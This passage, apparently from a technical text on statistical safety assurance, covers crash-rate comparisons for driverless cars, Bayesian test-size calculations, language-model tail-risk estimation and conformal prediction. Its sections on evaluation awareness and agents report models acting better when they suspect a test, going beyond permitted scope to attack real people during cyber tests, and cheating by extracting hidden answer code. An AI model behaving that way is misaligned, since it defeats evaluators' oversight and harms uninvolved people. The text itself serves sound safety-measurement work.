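In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). None of these crashes was fatal, but only about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over that distance at the human rate, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

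The number of miles needed also depends on what counts as a failure. RAND counts deaths on all US roads. Teoh and colleagues count vehicles involved in fatal crashes in four urban areas, excluding freeways, which gives a human rate of about 2.2 per 100 million miles. By that measure, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

Neither comparison covers freeways, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Waymo's figures also combine many software releases, so they don't establish how safe the current one is. They don't cover other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage. Rarer kinds of crash also need more data. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes between Waymo vehicles and cyclists, which is consistent with a rate between 0.38 and 3.7 times the human rate. Waymo's longer record has nine cyclist injury crashes, compared with 65 expected for human drivers.

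These crash rates don't measure the probability that the driving software fails. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo the main contributor in five of the 64 driverless crashes in the independent comparison, and possibly in another five. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate doesn't mean the cars drive as well as a careful person.

### Beliefs held before testing

RAND's calculation uses only test results. Bayesian inference can combine them with other evidence. The assessor first describes his or her beliefs about p as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates it with the results. Suppose the prior is uniform, with every value of p equally likely, as in Littlewood and Wright's rules. The chance of M tests without a failure is (1 − p)^M, so the updated distribution has density (M + 1)(1 − p)^M, and its average is

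E[p] = ∫₀¹ p · (M + 1)(1 − p)^M dp = 1/(M + 2)

After 29,956 correct readings, the expected failure probability of the reactor network is 1 in 29,958, or about 0.000033. This is a third of the 95% limit because it is an average rather than an upper bound.

A uniform prior barely reduces the amount of testing. Getting the expected failure probability down to 10⁻⁹ still takes about a billion tests.

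The uniform prior is also less neutral than it looks. Before any testing, it implies a 99.99% chance that the reactor network exceeds its limit of 1 failure in 10,000. If the assessor instead treats each tenfold range between 10⁻¹² and 1 as equally likely, that chance drops to 33%. When tests produce few failures or none, the conclusion can depend on which prior the assessor chooses.

### The least favourable prior

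Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Zhao applied to possibly correlated tests, requires only the beliefs that an assessor can defend, not a complete prior. Zhao and colleagues use two beliefs about a vehicle's fatality rate per mile:

- there is a probability θ that p is no higher than an engineering goal, g;
- p is no lower than some floor, such as 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or engine can fail however good the software is.

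They prove that the least favourable prior consistent with these beliefs contains only two values of p. It gives probability θ to a value x₁ between the floor and g, and probability 1 − θ to a value x₂ just above the limit b that the assessor wants to claim. After k fatal events in n miles, the confidence that p is at most b is

θA / (θA + (1 − θ)B), with A = x₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ and B = x₂ᵏ(1 − x₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

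A is the chance of the observed record if the vehicle is good, and B is the chance of that record if the vehicle is slightly too dangerous. The method uses the x₁ that minimizes A and the x₂ that maximizes B. If b is lower than g, the confidence is zero however long the test lasts, because the stated beliefs allow p to be exactly g.

With no fatal events, x₁ equals g and x₂ is practically equal to b. The number of miles needed for confidence c is then about

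n = ln[(c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (b − g)

In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the goal is to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. The engineering goal is to be 100 times safer. They give results for starting beliefs of 10% and 90%, and the other results come from the formula.

| Belief that the vehicle meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
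|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts out 90% sure therefore needs a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, and one who starts out 10% sure needs almost twice RAND's figure.

By the theorem, a single death raises the requirement for the assessor who was 90% sure from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The x₁ that makes the record least likely is now the floor, 10⁻¹⁵, because a vehicle with that fatality rate would almost never kill anyone. The requirement also depends heavily on the floor, which is hard to estimate. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹³ reduces the requirement to about 1.1 billion miles.

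The obvious objection is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Someone who is already 90% sure has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% sure, so 69 million miles of driving only have to roughly double the odds. RAND's 275 million miles would multiply them by about 19. The starting belief is also strong, because it concerns a rate of about one death in 10 billion miles, which no road test could have measured.

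The method at least makes this dependence easy to see. Anyone who finds 90% too generous can recalculate with 50%, whereas a complete prior can contain equally strong assumptions that nobody notices. But stating an assumption doesn't justify it, and Zhao and colleagues say that justifying strong enough beliefs for driverless vehicles is still an unsolved problem. The method also assumes that tests are independent, and Salako and Zhao showed that a small doubt about this can undo the conclusion.

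The best support for a strong belief may come from a part of the vehicle that doesn't use machine learning, such as a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults in long use. The belief then applies to the whole vehicle, and the network may fail often as long as the backup system catches its failures.

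Less extreme requirements are easier to support. If the reactor's assessor is 90% sure that the network's failure probability is at most 0.00001, about 8,300 correct readings support the 0.0001 limit with 95% confidence, instead of the 29,956 needed from testing alone. If the assessor is only 50% sure, about 32,700 are needed. A failure probability of 0.00001 is high enough that results from comparable networks in other plants could realistically justify the assessor's belief.

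### Starting with limited operation

In staged deployment, a system starts on a small scale, and its operator uses its record there to help decide whether to expand. Waymo, for example, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

The uniform prior gives a rough idea of the risk at each stage. After M cases without a failure, the chance that the next m cases also pass is

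(M + 1)/(M + m + 1)

Expanding the total of failure-free miles by a tenth has a 91% chance of success, and doubling it has a 50% chance. Growing from 1 million failure-free miles to 275 million has only a 1 in 275 chance, whether the operator does it in one step or fifty, because the probabilities of the steps multiply to the same number. That figure is pessimistic for a good vehicle, since one that is 100 times safer than human drivers has a 97% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

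Small stages therefore let the operator stop before there are many failures, though they don't make a failure less likely. A vehicle ten times as dangerous as human drivers would kill about 30 people in 275 million miles. On average, the first death would come after about 9 million miles, and an operator who stopped then would prevent most of the others.

The extra risk people face in the meantime depends on what would be used instead. A self-driving vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would be expected to kill three people in 275 million miles, about as many as ordinary cars would have killed. If the vehicle is worse, part of the extra risk falls on pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to it. A chemical plant can avoid most of this risk by running the network alongside the existing alarm without letting it control anything. This tests the network's labels, but not how operators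 will behave once they rely on them.

Evidence from one stage may not apply to the next. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above the human rate, based on very few miles. The 2020 paper by Zhao, Salako and colleagues extends conservative Bayesian inference to new environments and new software versions. The assessor has to state a belief about how the new failure rate relates to the old one, for instance that the new city is no harder to drive in. If that belief is wrong, the record from the first city may make the second look safer than it is.

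Stopping in time also requires prompt and complete data. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 crash records to 977 separate incidents and read the descriptions themselves, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. Kalra and Paddock recommend regulations designed from the start to change as the technology develops. A single crash can end a programme before the statistics are clear. Uber's programme closed after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's closed after one of its vehicles dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit.

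Staged deployment can't provide enough evidence for the strictest aviation requirements. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take about 820 years to complete the required 3 × 10¹⁰ failure-free hours. Most of the confidence in such a system has to come from other evidence, such as a formal proof or a backup simple enough for engineers to verify completely.

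## How many prompts and answers a language model test needs

The reactor network gives the same label every time it receives the same reading, so each reading needs to be tested only once. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and picks each token at random using probabilities that it calculates from the text so far. One harmless answer to a prompt therefore doesn't show that the next answer will be harmless.

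### Two layers of sampling

Chance decides both which prompts users send and which answer the model gives to each one. If π(x) is the share of requests that consist of prompt x, and r(x) is the chance that an answer to x is harmful, the failure probability per request is

p = Σ π(x) · r(x), summed over all prompts x

An assessor who draws 1,000 prompts at random from real use and takes one answer to each samples the variation in prompts and answers together. If all 1,000 answers are harmless, the failure-free formula gives an upper limit on p of about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows about 3,000 harmful answers per million requests.

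The limit applies only to the average failure probability across prompts. An average of 0.3% could mean that every prompt has a 0.3% chance of a harmful answer, or that 3 prompts in 1,000 always produce one. In the first case, anyone can get a harmful answer by repeating a request a few hundred times. In the second, most requests are safe no matter how often users repeat them. The assessor needs several answers per prompt to tell these cases apart.

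Extra answers don't necessarily lower the limit on p, though. Suppose the assessor takes ten answers to each of the 1,000 prompts, and all 10,000 are harmless. If r(x) is the same for every prompt, the limit drops to 0.03%. If some prompts always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, the limit stays at 0.3%, because the nine extra answers per prompt add no information. An assessor who doesn't know which case is true has to report 0.3%.

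Some claims are about individual prompts, for example that at most 1 prompt in 1,000 has more than a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. A prompt above that 1% mark gives itself away within m answers with a probability of at least 1 − 0.99ᵐ. With 95% confidence, the number of prompts n must therefore satisfy

(1 − 0.001 · (1 − 0.99ᵐ))ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Answers per prompt | Prompts needed | Total answers |
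|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 31,300 | 313,000 |
| 100 | 4,700 | 472,000 |
| 299 | 3,150 | 942,000 |

Testing with one answer per prompt requires the fewest answers in total, because a second harmful answer to the same prompt adds no new information about this claim. But good prompts are often harder to get than answers. Taking 100 answers to each prompt reduces the number of prompts needed by a factor of more than 60 and requires only about 60% more answers.

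*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) collected 50 answers from one small model to every question in six benchmarks and split each question's answers at random into two halves. Ranking the questions by how often the model got them right gave similar results in both halves, with a correlation of at least 0.85. So 25 answers are enough to separate easy questions from hard ones, but after 25 harmless answers to a dangerous request, r(x) could still be as high as 11%.

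The test also has to use the same settings as the real service. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so it generally gives the same answer each time it sees a prompt. A greedy test therefore samples only prompts, and a clean result doesn't apply to a service that picks tokens at random.

### The same request 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per prompt. They used 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without any of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Five models each answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with random sampling, and another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

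| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the last column, a request counts the same whether 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful or half of them are, and the figures can only rise as the number of answers grows, so they are not failure probabilities. The benchmark also consists entirely of harmful requests, so the results can't be converted into failures per million ordinary requests.

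With so many answers, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge is more accurate than this. A false-alarm rate above about 1 in 50,000 on that model's answers would probably have raised its figure above 17.9%.

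Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also tried importance sampling. They drew answers from a substitute model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the substitute.

Language models suit this method because they calculate a probability for every token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, so the weights are exact. In the traffic simulations described earlier, by contrast, nobody knew the natural probabilities of rare behaviour accurately. The weights of long answers can still vary enormously, as they can in long simulations. Angell and colleagues limited this variation by keeping the substitute close to the original model.

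With 500 to 1,000 answers, their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. They could estimate values of r(x) around 0.0001 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers would contain no harmful one about 95% of the time.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with any r(x) between about 0.0005 and 0.0018, and a single harmful answer is consistent with values that differ by a factor of more than 200. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful answer among the 10,000 ordinary ones, which were about four-fifths of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. There is therefore little evidence to confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. As in any importance sampling, the estimate will probably be too low if the original model can fail in ways that the substitute rarely does. The method also requires access to the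 model's weights, which outside assessors of commercial models usually lack.

The estimated risk can depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at drawing out harmful answers. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about 5 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording and 0.0015 in the worst rewording. The average risk over the 25 rewordings is therefore at least 0.00006, about 12 million times the estimate for the original. Even an exact measurement of r(x) for one wording can be a very poor guide to the risk when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

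If a share s of prompts have an r(x) above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated s from 30% of the rewordings and predicted the risk for the other 70% accurately. But they seem to have divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of new requests would be harder. The formula also can't reveal any risk if none of the tested prompts exceeds the threshold, because the estimate of s is then zero.

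### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict risks that are higher than any in the test. They look at how the highest values of r(x) grow as the number of prompts increases, then extend the trend:

1. Measure r(x) for each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln r(x)).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
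3. For a future set of n prompts, set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for the score: ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.
4. Convert the score back into a probability, rₙ = e^(−e^(−ψₙ)).

(In the paper, step 3 has a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the previous line.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of S(ψ) becomes nearly linear at high scores.

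If the highest risk is written as a power of ten, the formula divides the exponent by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the fitted line gives a highest risk of 10⁻⁶ for 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The factor is then 1.5, so the forecast is 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for 100,000, and 6.5% for a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these experiments, r(x) was the probability of one specific sentence, which takes much less computation than the probability that the model gives any harmful answer.

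The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test prompts instead of the ten riskiest, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of 250.

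The method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. That is good for a forecast but poor for a safety limit, because an assessor who used the forecast as an upper limit would be wrong about one time in three. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates in future work.

A smaller experiment sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The average error was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Checking for key information is closer to what an assessor wants to know, but the experiment used one model and left out substances for which the first 100 prompts already included a very risky prompt.

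Even an accurate forecast of the most dangerous prompt doesn't settle the total risk. The chance of at least one harmful answer when n prompts get one answer each is

1 − (1 − r(x₁)) · (1 − r(x₂)) · … · (1 − r(xₙ))

If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall risk by combining the measured risks with the extended tail.

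All these forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers can break this assumption by changing their prompts after seeing what works. The forecasts also assume that the trend among the ten riskiest prompts continues. Suppose 1 prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing the phrase. If it does, the ten highest scores all come from other prompts and, as with the narrow bump, are the same whether or not the phrase exists. A set of 90,000 prompts has an 83% chance of including it. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but popular services handle billions of prompts a day.

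### Getting it right every time

A user who relies on a model for routine work needs it to be right consistently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested consistency with questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and collected six answers to each question from 18 models. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries averaged 86%.

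If all errors were independent, the drop would be much larger. The five models averaged 96.9% on a single try, which would give sixteen correct answers in a row only 60% of the time. The results for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, show why the drop is smaller. It got 97.8% right on a single try and 97.5% right four times in a row, so it mostly got a given question either always right or always wrong, and repeating the question added little information. Requiring correct answers to all four questions in a group lowered the score to 92.4%.

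Among the twelve best models, failing one question in a group only weakly predicted failing the others, with a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20. The 544 questions therefore give about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones, by the design effect used earlier for runs of reactor readings. For models like these, an assessor with a fixed budget will usually learn more from a new variant of a question than from asking the same question again. Repeated answers are more useful for testing weaker models, which more often gave mixed results on the same question.

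While writing the test, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the 86% is not a success rate for easy questions in general. People also make mistakes on these questions, and individual human testers correctly answered 91% of the original questions (one per group).

### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that the model responds to a prompt the same way in a test as in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

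If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the usual sample counts still apply. At the other extreme, the model never fails while it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. Then only 4% of the cases are informative, so a thousand harmless answers are equivalent to 40, and the limit on p rises from 0.3% to 7.2%.

Using 25 times as many prompts would restore the 1,000 informative cases, but those cases wouldn't be a random sample of real use. The model is more likely to miss the signs of a test when a prompt looks routine, and routine prompts may rarely lead to failures. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. If it recognises every test prompt and behaves well on all of them, the results don't depend on how likely it is to fail in real use, so more prompts of the same kind can't help.

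Assessors therefore need evidence about how much recognition changes behaviour. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts, these tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. This is stronger evidence than suspicion alone, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the changes are, or whether they make the model look better or worse.

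An experiment can measure the effect by changing only what the model believes about its situation. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If these rates are typical, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test would understate how often it takes shortcuts by a factor of about five. However, the experiment used only one task, which was chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference.

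Researchers have also tried suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes an experiment that weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that its awareness of tests had been improving its results, though weakening those features may have had other effects.

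Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and when facing similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results substantially in opposite directions. An assessor therefore can't assume the failure rate in a test is an upper or lower limit on the rate in use.

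The number of runs needed to detect such a difference depends on how common the behaviour is. By the usual approximation, about 30 runs with the extra line and 30 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 34% to 7%. Detecting a drop from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 with the same probability would take about 235,000 of each. An assessor may therefore never be able to measure the effect on rare failures directly.

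A failure during a test still counts, even if the model recognised the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a case where Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem whether or not the model believes it is in a simulation.

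Using records of real use avoids much of the difficulty. OpenAI uses recent conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave, and argues that this evidence is less affected by models behaving differently when they are tested. But the conversations are private, so outside assessors usually can't get them.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a run of any length counts as one sample for a claim about whole runs. At an hour per run, the 29,956 failure-free runs needed for a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000 would take 3.4 years on one machine.

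The responses of the software and people around an agent also vary by chance, so a test has to sample them as well as the tasks and the model's own choices. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to conversations by multiplying the weights of successive answers and simulating the user's replies. They haven't tested this method, and an unrealistic simulated user would bias the estimate.

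Short test runs can make an agent look safer than it is. OpenAI advises that tests should match the type and length of the tasks agents perform in real use. Suppose an agent completes 299 ten-step runs without a failure, which puts an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate per run. A 200-step task is twenty times as long. If each ten-step stretch independently carries the same risk, the chance of at least one failure in the task could be as high as 18%. It could be higher still, because an agent 150 steps into a task may have more access and more accumulated mistakes than one that has just started.

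A few dozen runs are enough to detect failures that are common. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate is 10% to 36%. If all 43 runs had been clean, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate would still have been 6.7%.

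Those rates apply only to the tasks in the test. Recreating an incident and running it many times, as Järviniemi and colleagues did in simulation, can show how often an agent misbehaves once it is in that situation, but not how often the situation occurs in use.

Searching existing records covers far more runs. After three incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic found a fourth and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an initial scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

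Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, but most of those transcripts came from situations where such an incident was unlikely or impossible. An earlier search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access during a hacking test, or 1 in 47,000. This rate is about 2,500 times higher because it excludes most of the transcripts where an incident was unlikely or impossible, and it is much more relevant for an agent that takes part in hacking tests. The larger search may also have missed some incidents. It found all four known ones, but with 95% confidence this shows only that it misses no more than about 53% of similar cases.

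Assessors must also decide what counts as a failure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. More runs would have reduced the random error, but METR would still have had to decide whether to count a correct answer as a success when the model had used a forbidden shortcut.

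## What the resulting guarantee covers and how to state it

A guarantee can be correct and still give no assurance about the states that matter most. Formal proofs have this weakness when they cover only the region near known data.

### Proofs with gaps between them

DeepSafe, the clustering method of Gopinath and colleagues, tries to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in a ball around the centroid of each group of inputs with the same label. The ball extends only to the members' average distance from the centroid, because the largest distance would take in the group's edges, where the correct label is more likely to change. The method also skips groups with few members relative to their radius. For each wrong label, a formal tool searches the ball for a point that scores at least as high for that label as for the right one. If it proves that no such point exists for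 any wrong label, the ball counts as a safe region.

A proof against only some wrong labels can still be useful. In a car, for example, never mistaking a red light for green matters more than never mistaking green for yellow. In the version that Grese and Pasareanu describe, the tool also computes how large a radius it can verify around each centroid.

Gopinath and colleagues tried DeepSafe on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using 2.66 million inputs with known labels. Clustering produced 7,100 groups with more than one member, and they checked the 40 densest for up to 12 hours each. The tool proved 18 regions completely safe and nine safe against some wrong labels, ran out of time on three without proving anything, and found counterexamples in six. The paper doesn't account for the other four. When they limited the search to more realistic inputs, counterexamples remained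 in four of the six regions. The system's developers confirmed that these were real errors but considered them borderline cases. On a network that reads handwritten digits, none of the ten densest regions was completely safe.

The proofs also covered a smaller region than the clusters. For ACAS Xu, the clustering used straight-line distance, but the tool could only handle distance measured as the sum of the absolute differences in each input. The proved region is therefore a diamond inside the cluster's ball, with only about 5% of the ball's volume in five dimensions.

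In later results for ACAS Xu, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) reports 125 completely safe regions and 52 that are safe against particular wrong labels. In one of the completely safe regions, the network always advises that there is no conflict. This region contains every scaled input whose absolute differences from (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) add up to no more than 0.28. If each scaled input spans a range of 1, the region fills at most 0.046% of the input space, and 125 regions of the same size would fill less than 6%.

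With more inputs, the gaps can take up nearly all of the space. Twenty-five discs of radius 0.1, arranged five by five, fill 79% of a square with sides of length 1. The same arrangement in a ten-dimensional cube takes 9.8 million balls and fills only 0.25% of it. A ball of radius r in ten dimensions has a volume of π⁵r¹⁰/120, so 10,000 separate balls of radius 0.1 fill about 0.00026% of the cube.

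Balls that fill little of the cube could still contain nearly all real readings. If the reactor's pressure always rises with its temperature, most combinations of the two never occur, and real readings may occupy very little of the cube. The assessor can check the balls' coverage by counting how many fresh readings fall inside them. If 9,900 out of 10,000 do, the proofs cover about 99% of operation. The remaining 1% is a hundred times the share of abnormal readings, so every abnormal reading could fall in a gap. This is quite likely with DeepSafe, because it starts with the densest groups, and abnormal readings are too rare to form dense ones.

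Some methods search the whole input space instead of starting from data. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) studies how to find every region where a property holds. The hull method of Li and colleagues measures its regions by probability instead of volume, but needs a known input distribution.

A proof can also succeed where the label itself is wrong, which Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge can happen if the training data are unrepresentative.

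### Rare failures with large consequences

A limit on the failure probability does not limit how far the failures can fall outside the estimated range. Suppose 99.9% of simulated reactor runs end below 300°C and the rest end near 600°C. An estimate that the reactor can reach only 300°C misses only 0.1% of runs, but it is wrong by about 300 degrees. Liu and colleagues point out that many sampling guarantees permit this kind of error, and their lower bound shows how many samples it can take to rule it out.

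The costs of different failures can vary even more than their probabilities. Suppose a needless alarm costs the plant $100 and a missed runaway temperature costs $100 million. A network that raises a needless alarm on 1 reading in 10,000 costs the plant an average of one cent per reading. A network that misses every runaway temperature but makes no other mistakes fails on 1 reading in 500,000. It fails fifty times less often than the first network but costs an average of $200 per reading.

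The plant therefore needs a separate tolerance for runaway temperatures. To keep the cost of missed runaways to one cent per reading, the network must miss no more than 1 in 20,000 runaways. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 59,900 simulated runaways without a miss, twice as many tests as the original claim about all readings required.

### Right on average and wrong for a group

Conformal prediction is a way to attach a guarantee to each answer a network gives. The answer becomes a range of values or a set of labels, which contains the truth with a chosen probability. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version called split conformal prediction. Suppose a network predicts the reactor's temperature in ten minutes' time, and the engineers want ranges that are right 95% of the time:

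1. Set aside n past readings that nobody used in training. These are the calibration data.
2. For each one, calculate the difference between the predicted and actual temperatures.
3. Sort the differences from smallest to largest, and take the one in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new prediction, report a range that extends this far above and below it.

With n = 999, the engineers take the 950th smallest difference. If the new reading comes from the same distribution as the calibration data, its difference is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 differences, so there is a 95% chance that the range contains the true temperature. This holds no matter how bad the network is, although a bad network will have very wide ranges.

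The 95% guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all readings. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25. At the reactor, the ranges could be wrong for every abnormal reading, and overall coverage would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Ideally, the coverage would be 95% for each individual input, but Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. As Barber and colleagues restate the result, if no single input has a positive probability, any method with this guarantee and no such assumptions must give ranges of infinite average length at almost every input. The outcome could change abruptly at any input missing from the data, as with the narrow bump, so no finite range is safe unless the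 assessor can justify assuming that outcomes change smoothly.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share s of cases, however the group is defined. Ranges that miss the truth in at most 0.05s of all cases achieve this, because they can miss it in at most 0.05s/s, or 5%, of any such group. For groups of at least 10%, this takes 99.5% coverage overall. They proved that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the distribution. Extending the guarantee to every group as rare as one abnormal kind, or 1 in 500,000, would mean missing the truth at most once in 10 million cases. Split conformal prediction would then need about 10 million calibration readings to give a finite range.

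The problem is much easier if engineers define the groups in advance, because they can calibrate each group separately. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) describes coverage across predefined groups as a pragmatic compromise. For 95% coverage, each group needs at least 19 calibration readings. With fewer, the position needed in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the range becomes infinite.

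Nineteen readings is a bare minimum, since the width of the range then depends entirely on the largest of 19 differences. With 19, about one calibration set in twenty would give the group less than 85% coverage. To be 95% confident that a group's coverage is at least 95%, engineers need 59 readings, the same as the failure-free count for a 5% tolerance. The 50 abnormal kinds would then need 2,950 chosen cases. If the readings come from random sampling instead, rare groups take far longer to fill, as *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) notes.

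These groups also have to be recognisable when a reading arrives. Operators know whether the reactor is starting up or running steadily, but they don't know which fault is present, because that is what the network is meant to find. If the network names the fault, engineers can instead set a separate threshold for each label using past cases of that fault, though they can't do this for a kind of fault that isn't on the list. The network then reports every label that passes its own threshold, which may be several.

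### Handing over to a fallback

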